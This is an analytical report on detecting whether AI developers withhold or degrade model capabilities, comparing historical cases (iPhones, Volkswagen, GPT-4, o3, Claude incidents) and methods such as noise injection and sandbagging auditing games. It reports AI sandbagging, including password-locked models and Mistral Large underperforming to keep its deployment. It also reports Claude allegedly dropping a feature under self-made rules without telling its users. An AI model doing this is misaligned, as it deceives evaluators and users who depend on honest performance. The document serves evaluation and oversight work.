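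Timing doesn't help much either. Interconnects estimates that at least two months passed between the end of training and the public release of a Mythos-class model, but notes that the date of the limited release is an imperfect guide. A two-month delay is hard to distinguish from the ordinary gaps between releases. Developers also test finished models before release, so the delay could be due to caution, a shortage of computing power or ordinary launch preparation.

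OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra left outsiders even less to study. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Without public scores, outsiders can't tell how much more capable it was than GPT-6 Astra, if at all, or therefore how much capability OpenAI withheld. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The skipped version number was weak evidence of an unreleased model, because companies skip numbers for many reasons, and no benchmark result pointed to one.

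## Earlier inferences from performance data, right and wrong

Anthropic disclosed most of its 2026 restrictions itself, so they show only what outsiders might have found on their own. Apple and Volkswagen secretly changed how their products performed, and outsiders caught both companies by measuring the products. People who accuse AI developers of secretly weakening their models have a poorer record. They have often been right that something had changed but wrong about what changed or why.

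### Apple's slowed iPhones

In September 2017, users of Geekbench, an app that measures how fast a device's processor runs, complained about slow iPhones. John Poole, founder of the company that makes the app, couldn't find an obvious cause or reproduce the problem. In December, a Reddit user reported that a new battery brought a slow iPhone back to full speed. This was puzzling because an old battery should run out sooner but shouldn't slow the processor.

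Geekbench uploads its users' results to a public database. Poole used about 120,000 of these results to chart scores from the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7 under several versions of iOS, Apple's phone software, leaving out phones in low-power mode (Geekbench, 2017). Poole gave the number of results in *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*, a presentation for the Canadian parliament (Poole, 2018).

Under iOS 10.2.0, the iPhone 6s scores formed one peak around the average. Under 10.2.1, four smaller peaks also appeared, all at lower scores. The iPhone 7's scores didn't begin to split this way until iOS 11.2.0. Poole reasoned that batteries wear out too gradually to have caused such an abrupt change between software versions. He inferred that Apple had probably added code that slowed the processor once a battery had deteriorated past a certain point.

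Apple confirmed this within days. In a statement that iFixit reproduces, the company said it had introduced the feature on the iPhone 6, 6s and SE and extended it to the iPhone 7 with iOS 11.2, the version at which Poole's charts showed the iPhone 7's results changing.

Poole could compare each iPhone 6s with thousands of other phones that had the same processor, instead of estimating how fast it should be. The change could also be dated, because it appeared with one software version. The large number of results revealed the separate peaks, which suggest that the software was holding processors at a few fixed speeds. An average would have shown only a modest decline, which ordinary wear might have explained. Owners could also make the effect disappear by replacing the battery, and there is no equally simple test for Tarn 3.

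People with slow phones are more likely to run a speed test, so the charts may overstate how many phones Apple had slowed. But this bias can't easily explain why the extra peaks were missing under one version of iOS and present under the next.

Poole's charts didn't show why Apple had slowed old phones. Some owners believed Apple did it to sell new ones. Poole passed on another Reddit user's guess that Apple was trying to stop phones from shutting down without warning when worn batteries couldn't supply enough power at full speed. Apple gave the same reason. Either motive would have produced the same scores.

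### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2014 Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation. They used portable instruments to measure nitrogen oxide emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, and compared the results with the American legal limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 generally stayed at or below the limit, except on some hilly rural roads. Both Volkswagens met the limit on the standard laboratory test.

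As with the iPhones, the researchers compared the same machine in two conditions. The BMW acted as a control, because it should also have failed badly if the instruments had been faulty or if no diesel car could meet the limit outside a laboratory. The ratios were also far too large to be due to chance, whereas the suspicious gaps in AI benchmarks are usually a few percentage points.

The researchers reported high emissions but didn't accuse Volkswagen of cheating. A broken part or an engine badly tuned for real traffic could also have caused the emissions, and Volkswagen offered explanations of this kind for more than a year. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the company blamed technical issues and unexpected driving conditions. It also recalled cars for a software repair that helped very little. Volkswagen admitted the cheating only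 after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. Its software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise a laboratory test, and ran the full emission controls only during one.

Volkswagen's cars performed better on the test than on the road, which is the reverse of sandbagging. An AI developer would do the same if it gave testers a stronger model than its customers get.

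### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become worse, and some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, appeared to confirm the decline. They tested the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered through its API. They asked each version whether each of the same 500 numbers was prime, and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version.

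The drop in accuracy between the March and June versions of GPT-4 was clearly too large to be chance, but all 500 test numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested numbers that weren't prime, and the March version still nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". When every number is prime, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, even if neither can recognise a prime.

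The June score was also far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, but this was because the model habitually gave one answer and the answer key was one-sided in the other direction. A tester therefore has to check that the correct answers are a mix of yes and no before treating a below-chance score as a sign of sandbagging.

The programming test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. They argued that the study had found a change in behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt), not a loss of capability (what it can do with the right prompt). A change in behaviour can still cause trouble for customers whose software depends on the old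 answers.

Chen and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 500 primes and 500 other numbers. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. The June version really was worse at this task with this prompt, so the reply had not explained the whole decline. The March version had usually written out its reasoning, while the June version tended to ignore the instruction to do so and give a one-word answer. That fits a change in behaviour, since a model can score worse because it stops working step by step, even if it is still able to. A tester could have checked for that ability by finding a prompt that made the June version reason again. Neither experiment could have shown whether OpenAI had meant to weaken the model.

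### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. No other model had solved more than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, found that it solved about 10%. Critics accused OpenAI of misleading the public.

Chance doesn't explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or let the model compute for longer, or that the gap might have come from the difference in problem sets. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, obtained with less computing power, that was close to Epoch AI's result, but most people remembered only the higher one.

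The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its ARC-AGI puzzles in December, reported that the released o3 was also a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and other products. Every computing level OpenAI sold was lower than those used in the December tests. The early version had scored 76% at the lower of its two computing levels, while the released version scored 53% at its medium level.

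OpenAI had therefore shown the public a stronger system than the one it sold. Under a broad definition this was withholding, but the December version was very expensive to run, and it is debatable whether OpenAI "could readily release" something that few customers would pay for. The FrontierMath gap doesn't measure how much capability OpenAI withheld, because the model, the computing power, the problems and possibly the scaffold all changed at once. An outsider could have separated these causes by running both versions on the same problems with the same settings, but only OpenAI and its invited testers could use the December version.

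### Claude in August and September 2025

In late August 2025, users complained that Claude was making careless mistakes. Many suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving a weaker model when demand was high. Their evidence was mainly screenshots and personal experience, and few people had run the same tasks repeatedly before and after the supposed change.

In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It blamed three bugs. One, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. Another made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, caused by a fault in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips, could make a model drop the most likely next word.

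At first the routing bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if the model had failed all of them, a benchmark score of 80% would have fallen by only 0.64 points. A change to the routing system on 29 August made the bug more frequent, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. On the same assumptions, a benchmark run in that hour would have lost nearly 13 points, while one run a week earlier would have looked normal.

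The bug also affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next requests were likely to go there too. One person could repeatedly get poor responses while a colleague noticed nothing, and the first person could easily mistake this for deliberate throttling. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

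The users were right that Claude had become worse. They could have tested their explanation, that Anthropic was throttling Claude to cope with demand, by running a fixed set of tasks every hour for several days. If they were right, scores should have fallen during busy hours and recovered overnight. The stray Thai characters were a clue that the decline was not deliberate, because a company gains nothing by adding them to an English answer.

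### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. On 23 April Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes three changes to the software around the model.

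| Change | Dates | Was it deliberate? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes, to reduce long delays | Less reasoning, unless the user raised the setting |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Removing it once was, but a bug removed it on every later turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
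| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Yes, but Anthropic had not expected it to reduce quality | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Users who suspected that Anthropic had chosen to give them less reasoning were right about the change on 4 March. Anthropic's tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, and the company accepted that in return for faster answers. But it explained the change in a message inside the product. Users could also switch back to high effort, so the change doesn't meet the definition of withholding, although most users kept the weaker default.

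Outsiders could also have tested whether the change in effort level was the cause, much as iPhone owners could by fitting a new battery. Anyone could have run twenty tasks at medium effort, then run them again at high effort. A large recovery in performance would have identified the cause within a day. Outsiders could also have sent the same tasks directly to the API, which Anthropic reports was unaffected. If the model had done well through the API but badly in Claude Code, the surrounding software would have been the likely cause. Willison (2026), an independent developer, concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints had real causes, but that these lay in the surrounding software rather than the models.

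The best-known benchmark evidence from this period was unsound. In April BridgeMind, a company that runs its own leaderboard, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test of how often models invent facts, and presented this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from thirty. On the six tasks in both runs, the model had done almost as well as before, and a single invented answer accounted for most of the small difference. If each task counted as either right or wrong, a score of 83.3% on six tasks would have a standard error of 15 points, as large as the reported drop.

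Claude Code had declined, but this test was not evidence of it. A benchmark might also have missed the real problems. The instruction to write less caused a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, and the model normally solves about 70% of the tasks, each version would have to attempt around 1,800 tasks for the drop to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Anthropic had tested that instruction for several weeks and found no decline. It found the drop only when it used a wider set of evaluations and removed the prompt's lines one at a time. The idle-session bug would not have appeared in a test that ran each task without a long break.

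### The sabotage claims of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had once worked for Anthropic on contract, wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Another user's post comparing training curves from Claude and Google's Gemini Neon reached 1.2 million views. Three days later Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the dating company Keeper, wrote that Claude had secretly added rules to Keeper's code to ignore users' preferences about skin tone, and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ (Pearl 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*).

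Keeper's evidence came from an audit by another AI model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kozloski shared a test in which a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important. The code discarded the whole entry, including the eye colour. Keeper estimated that this had happened to about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks. It was still gathering its evidence about the IQ model.

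Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". Anthropic thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. This fits Kozloski's description of an agent that seemed to agree to a feature, then later removed it without reporting it. The company also said the behaviour occurs in models without its recent limits on AI research skills, according to *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of TechCrunch's report.

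If Keeper's test is accurate, Claude did change the code against the engineers' wishes. But the test doesn't show that Anthropic wanted this to happen, or that Claude couldn't write the feature. Keeper could have learned more by giving Claude the same instructions in several fresh sessions, then replacing skin tone with hair colour, then trying other companies' models. If Claude dropped only skin tone, a trained reluctance to sort people by race would be a likely cause, though that wouldn't show that Anthropic meant Claude to act on it secretly. If Claude dropped hair colour just as often, the cause would be how it handles long tasks.

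Several accusers also cited Claude's own admissions. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, objected that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user after a long session, even for a good decision. An apology is then about equally likely whether or not the model did anything wrong, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Breunig also noted that nobody seemed to have published complete records or a repeatable experiment.

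Breunig gives an innocent explanation for some of the complaints. Developers train models to work through long tasks without asking many questions, so the models make many choices that the user never sees. In Breunig's own experiments, Claude treated offhand remarks as instructions and silently changed several variables before the next run. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Telling the model to change one thing at a time mostly solved the problem, which would be surprising if Claude had been trying to ruin the work.

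Anthropic had, however, imposed a related restriction. When it launched Claude Fable 5.2, it announced that it had limited some of the model's AI research skills during training. It said the model performed at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks such as optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Breunig also points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than the open-weight model GLM-5.3. A cap on particular skills should produce this kind of selective shortfall, and here the developer had already confirmed the cap. The low score is evidence only of that cap, not that the model secretly damages its users' work.

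Xinya Du tested the accusation more carefully in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), keeping the model and the tasks the same and changing only what Claude Code was told about the purpose of its code. Some sessions got the plain task, some were also told that the code would become training data for a new model, and some were told both that and that no human would review it. One task was to write kernels that ran faster than the standard version and still gave correct results. The other was to fix a planted bug in a program that trains a small language model.

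In the first kernel experiment, with eight model designs, the success rate fell from 92% with the plain task to 69% with the full description. In a larger run with 36 designs, the gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), a German account of the study, points out that Claude did worse with the middle description than with the full one in that run. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude works less well the more clearly it is helping a rival. Claude found the right repair for the planted bug every time.

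Part of the original gap seems to have come from the time limit. Sessions with the full description ran longer, and 39% of them hit the 20-minute limit, compared with 5% of the plain ones. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes an expanded version of the study with 855 sessions. With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten kernels passed under every description. Sessions with the full description still took 25% longer.

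According to KIberblick, Du regards the extra work as inconsistent with sandbagging. But planting a subtle fault could also take extra steps, which weakens that argument. The similar pass rates are better evidence, because Du's tests checked the kernels and ignored what Claude reported about them. However, the study's first version tested only Opus 5.5, although Fable 5.2 is the model whose skills Anthropic had limited. It had no comparison with other companies' models or with tasks unrelated to AI. In the first kernel experiment, comments in the checking program also revealed what the study was about, which might have affected Claude's behavior.

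### What separated the sound inferences from the unsound

The best inferences rested on a comparison in which little else had changed, and on an effect that outsiders could turn on or off.

| Case | Comparison | Could outsiders make the effect disappear? | Who established the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones, 2017 | Same phone models, different software | Yes, with a new battery | Poole, then Apple |
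| Volkswagen, 2014–15 | Same cars, road and laboratory | Yes, by running the laboratory test | Regulators and Volkswagen |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Two versions, same questions, but all with one answer | Partly, by balancing the questions | Outside researchers |
| o3, 2024–25 | Different models, settings and problems | No | Epoch AI, the ARC Prize Foundation and OpenAI |
| Claude, 2025 | Mostly memory and screenshots | No | Anthropic |
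| Claude Code, 2026 | Mostly memory, and a rerun with different tasks | Yes, for the effort setting | Anthropic |
| Sabotage claims, 2026 | Mostly anecdotes, until Du's study | Keeper didn't report trying | Still in dispute |

Poole also had a measurable baseline in other phones of the same model, and the emissions researchers had one in the same car tested in a laboratory. By contrast, the forum chart that put recent Claude models on a separate line from OpenAI's had no measured baseline, no repeated runs and nothing to switch off.

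Poole and the emissions researchers were also careful about what they claimed. Poole inferred that Apple had limited processor speed, but couldn't tell from the scores why. The researchers reported that two cars exceeded the emissions limit on the road, and left regulators to find out how. The accusations against AI developers usually began by alleging intent, which the evidence supported least.

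Even so, users' complaints deserve attention as signs of a fault. In both 2025 and spring 2026, users noticed a real decline before Anthropic's evaluations could reproduce it. Users were much less reliable at judging whether the decline was deliberate.

Several of the explanations that cleared a developer came from the developer itself. Anthropic investigated itself in 2025 and in spring 2026, and it also supplied the account of overcaution in November. OpenAI supplied part of the explanation for o3. A denial by itself is weak evidence, because a company that had throttled its model would have a strong reason to blame bugs, just as Volkswagen blamed technical issues.

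An explanation deserves more weight when outsiders can check it, or when it includes something embarrassing. Anthropic's account of Claude Code does fairly well on both counts. Anthropic gives dates and version numbers, which users can compare with their own records, and admits that it knowingly lowered the default effort. The account also includes the sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that silently weakened its answers on AI research. The sentence may have been true in April, but it no longer held in June.

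In November Arbus wrote that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research while serving its models. Outsiders can test this claim by repeating Du's experiment on Fable 5.2 and comparing the results with matched tasks from other fields and with another company's model.

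## Evidence that goes beyond public scores

Suppose Tarn 3's chemistry shortfall remains after a rerun with matched settings, a correction for how many scores people searched, and a review of the answers marked wrong. More leaderboard results will then add little, because thin training data, commercial priorities and a deliberate cap would all lead to the same results. Outsiders can learn more by changing one thing at a time and seeing how the model responds, though their access limits what they can change.

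### Repeating the same questions

A tester with a paid account can ask Tarn 3 the same questions every week with the same settings. This can reveal a cap that Tarn adds after launch, but not one that was there from the first day, because the scores would stay the same. The tester should also run the questions on an open-weight model stored on their own computer. Its weights can't change, so if its score falls too, the testing software is at fault.

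Benchmarks are an expensive way to watch a model for changes. DailyBench tested five models four times a day, and its creator gave up after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper method. They sent each model the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Most changes to a model's weights shift these probabilities slightly, whatever subject the developer was working on. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour this way costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions.

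One study monitored 189 endpoints (each a single model served by a single company) for more than four months. It found 37 sudden shifts, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the companies asked about earlier shifts, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish new hardware from a new model, or an improvement from a decline, so a shift is only a reason to run the full benchmark again.

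Only 23% of the endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, disclosed token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its replies alone. At the lowest temperature setting, a model nearly always starts its reply to a given prompt with the same token. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the reply may start with either. A tiny change in the model's weights breaks the tie. To find border inputs, a tester sends many random prompts three times each and keeps the ones that get different replies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested.

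Neither method is well suited to finding a narrow cap. A filter that acts only on chemistry questions wouldn't change the reply to "x", so the tester would have to use chemistry prompts for monitoring. Every detection method in the 2025 comparison also struggled with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, because it changes a model so little. Anthropic named this kind of fine-tuning as one of the methods for its silent safeguard on Claude Fable 5.

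### A matched-task test

Matched tasks can reveal a cap that was there from launch, because they compare a model's performance on two topics instead of on two dates. Suppose someone claims that Tarn trained Tarn 3 to do badly at chemistry involving explosives. A tester writes 200 pairs of equation-balancing problems. Both problems in a pair take the same steps and supply all the formulas, but one is about a fertiliser and the other about an explosive. The tester counts refusals separately, since the claim is about wrong answers.

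Only the split pairs, in which Tarn 3 gets one problem right and the other wrong, help to distinguish the two subjects. If Tarn 3 solves only the fertiliser problem in 42 pairs and only the explosives problem in 18, the gap is 24 out of 200, or 12 percentage points. McNemar's test compares this split with tosses of a fair coin. Sixty tosses would divide at least as unevenly as 42 to 18 only about three times in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

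The number of pairs a tester needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. This table assumes that 30% of pairs are split and that the tester wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

| True gap between the subjects | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 940 |
| 10 points | about 235 |
| 15 points | about 100 |
| 20 points | about 55 |

On the same assumptions, a test with 100 pairs would miss a true 10-point gap more than half the time.

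The explosives problems may be harder than the problems they are paired with. The tester can correct for this by subtracting a rival model's gap on the same pairs, but that adds the noise in the rival's results. With 200 pairs, the smallest gap the tester could detect 80% of the time rises from about 11 points to about 15.

A third version of each problem, on an unpleasant topic outside the alleged cap, such as the chemistry of decomposing bodies, would help to identify the cause. If Tarn 3 did as badly on those problems as on the explosives ones, a general reluctance would explain the results better than a cap on explosives. Claude 3 Sonnet's false claim that it couldn't draw is an example of such reluctance.

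A clear result would show that the subject matter makes Tarn 3 perform worse at a skill it has, but not that Tarn intended this.

### Comparing the same model at different companies

Several companies may sell the same named model. If Tarn 3 does badly at chemistry through Tarn's own API but well through a cloud company's, the cause is probably how Tarn serves the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two endpoints serve the same model. In its basic form, the tester gives both endpoints 25 short passages from Wikipedia to continue, about ten times each, then counts how often two continuations have the same token or character in the same position. If the models are identical, a continuation from endpoint A should resemble one from endpoint B as closely as it resembles another from A. The distance between the endpoints is:

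**distance = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B**

The tester can then randomly shuffle the continuations between the two endpoints many times. If the shuffled groups are rarely as far apart as the real ones, the endpoints probably differ.

With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models against the weights Meta had published. Eleven differed, including all of Perplexity's. Some differed from Meta's weights more than a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

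A model can be different without being worse. On a programming test, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model, so the test can show that two endpoints for Tarn 3 differ, but not which one serves the real Tarn 3. If the endpoints match, Tarn may still have built a cap on capability into the weights that both companies use.

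In one simulation, Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, and the test detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia passages. If a developer trains down one skill after launch, outsiders may therefore be able to detect it from the model's output on unrelated subjects.

A company could also swap models for only some requests, as a fallback does. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) extends endpoint testing to this case by estimating the share of requests sent to a substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines several ways companies can try to defeat such tests, including random substitution and evading benchmarks.

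### Disturbing the weights

Outsiders who have a model's weights can try to recover a hidden skill. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding small random numbers to the weights. This should make an ordinary model worse, but it might raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting the underperformance before it destroys the skill.

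The researchers tried 100 levels of noise, with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. A ratio of 1 means that noise never raised the score. The average ratio was significantly higher for models told to do badly than for the same models told to do their best, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark tested for significance. On school science questions, the ratio for Microsoft's Phi-3-medium was 10.3 when it was told to fail and 1.03 otherwise. Since no score can exceed 100%, a ratio of 10.3 means that the model scored below 10% without noise, which is far worse than guessing, and few real caps on capability would be so crude.

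They also tested password-locked models, which are trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. Noise raised one such model's mathematics score about fivefold, but it didn't improve the score when the prompt included the password.

### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute later gave noise injection and nine other methods a harder test in Taylor and colleagues' game, mentioned earlier. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were Cedar and Oak. Cedar underperformed on most tests unless the prompt began with a particular string of characters. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had four-space indentation instead of two. The red team had trained both to imitate a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

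The other three models were normal, but two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internals, and it classified one of the five correctly. It missed Cedar and wrongly flagged all three normal models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

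The table gives results for all ten methods. The researchers tried noise, sandbagging probes and sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew the answers. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern, such as deception, in a model's internal calculations. A sparse autoencoder breaks those calculations into parts that people can try to label.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
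| Reading the models' answers | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on normal models |
| Trying different prompts | Some normal models improved more than Cedar |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in case it gave itself away | Sandbagging models incriminated themselves no more often than normal ones |
| Deception probes | Pointed to Cedar, but double negatives set off false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes | About as useful as deception probes, and missed Oak |
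| Adding noise | Slightly larger gains where a model was sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some suspicious signs, but false alarms remained likely |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored all the hidden skill, but also improved some normal models |
| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement |

Taylor and colleagues found an average noise ratio of 1.09 where Cedar and Oak were underperforming and 1.04 where they weren't. The difference was statistically significant but far too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

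Training on one correct answer was the most effective method, but its results are easy to misread. In a check after the game, it raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the gain greatly overstated how much Oak had been hiding. The same kind of training also raised a normal model's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points. A tester who used it on Tarn 3 would need to know how much comparable models gain from it.

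Yew's case shows that a wrong baseline can lead evaluators to suspect sandbagging where there is none. The blue team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. Yew was actually a small model whose size had been padded, and its results were ordinary for a small model.

The game included too few models to give reliable error rates. In an easier trial round, the blue team detected one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no normal ones. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a way to design interventions that recover hidden skills, but warns that a bad actor could use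 the same method to train sandbagging that resists those interventions.

### A recovered skill doesn't identify who hid it

Random noise contains no information about chemistry. If adding it made Tarn 3 much better at chemistry, and didn't do the same for comparable models, Tarn 3 must already have had the knowledge, and something was preventing the model from using it. Tarn, the model itself or an accident could be responsible.

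Tice and colleagues' experiments include two of these cases. Researchers had trained the password-locked mathematics model to hide its skill. Nobody had trained or told Mistral Large, another model in the study, to do badly. Researchers told it to do its best, but its files included a note that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well on arithmetic. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and its reasoning included a statement that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. With the right noise, it solved all 30. The scores rose in both cases, so identifying who had caused the underperformance depended on knowing each model's history.

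Taylor and colleagues describe how a developer could hide a model's capability by mistake. A company might try to remove a dangerous skill but only hide it. It might also train a model to stop refusing requests and get one that complies but does the work badly.

### Records and witnesses

Evidence of intent has to come from people or documents. The most useful evidence would be internal test results from before and after a restriction, along with a record of the decision to impose it. An outside auditor with access to training records could ask for both, and could check that the version Tarn tested is the version it sells. System cards can also contain such evidence, and the one for Claude Fable 5 revealed the model's silent safeguard. But the developer chooses most of what goes into a system card.

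California's SB 53 limits that choice somewhat. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new model or substantially modify an old one, they must publish its intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crimes or loss of control.

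The duty to publish restrictions on uses could plausibly cover a filter that refuses questions about nerve agents. It much less clearly covers deliberately worse answers, since users may still ask whatever they like. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Tarn rigged a bioweapons test and published the low score as genuine, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A hidden cap on a model's ability in ordinary chemistry would probably fall outside that ban.

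Public reporting mostly doesn't cover models that a company keeps private, either. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish, if they describe and justify the redactions where possible.

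The EU's AI Act requires more documentation. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical records, including test results, that regulators can request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties cover the model on sale and the risks it creates.

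Neither law requires a developer to tell the public that it has, or could readily release, a more capable model than the one it sells. Neither imposes a general duty on developers to disclose that they have weakened a model's answers on a harmless subject.

Staff could reveal what the law doesn't require companies to report. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, but its special protections cover only those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer at Tarn who had helped to weaken its chemistry answers might not qualify, and weakening them might not be illegal.

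Audits are still voluntary in California. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new system of government-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 2027, and a register of AI auditors that begins in 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory independent verification. A November press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), announced the next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Even compulsory audits would reveal a cap on chemistry capability only if they covered capabilities withheld from the public as well as dangers.

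### Four verdicts

Outsiders often see an odd score and immediately conclude that the company is hiding something. Four more precise verdicts would help. Each applies only to the model version and skill tested.

| Verdict | Least evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained gap | A shortfall from a stated baseline that is too large for chance, allowing for the number of scores searched. It persists in a rerun with matched settings, after checks for refusals and grading errors | Almost every cause, including a bad baseline |
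| Gap consistent with a cap | A named cap predicted the pattern in advance, and new questions confirmed it. Comparable models don't show it, and the innocent explanations that outsiders can test have failed | Causes that outsiders can't test, such as the training data |
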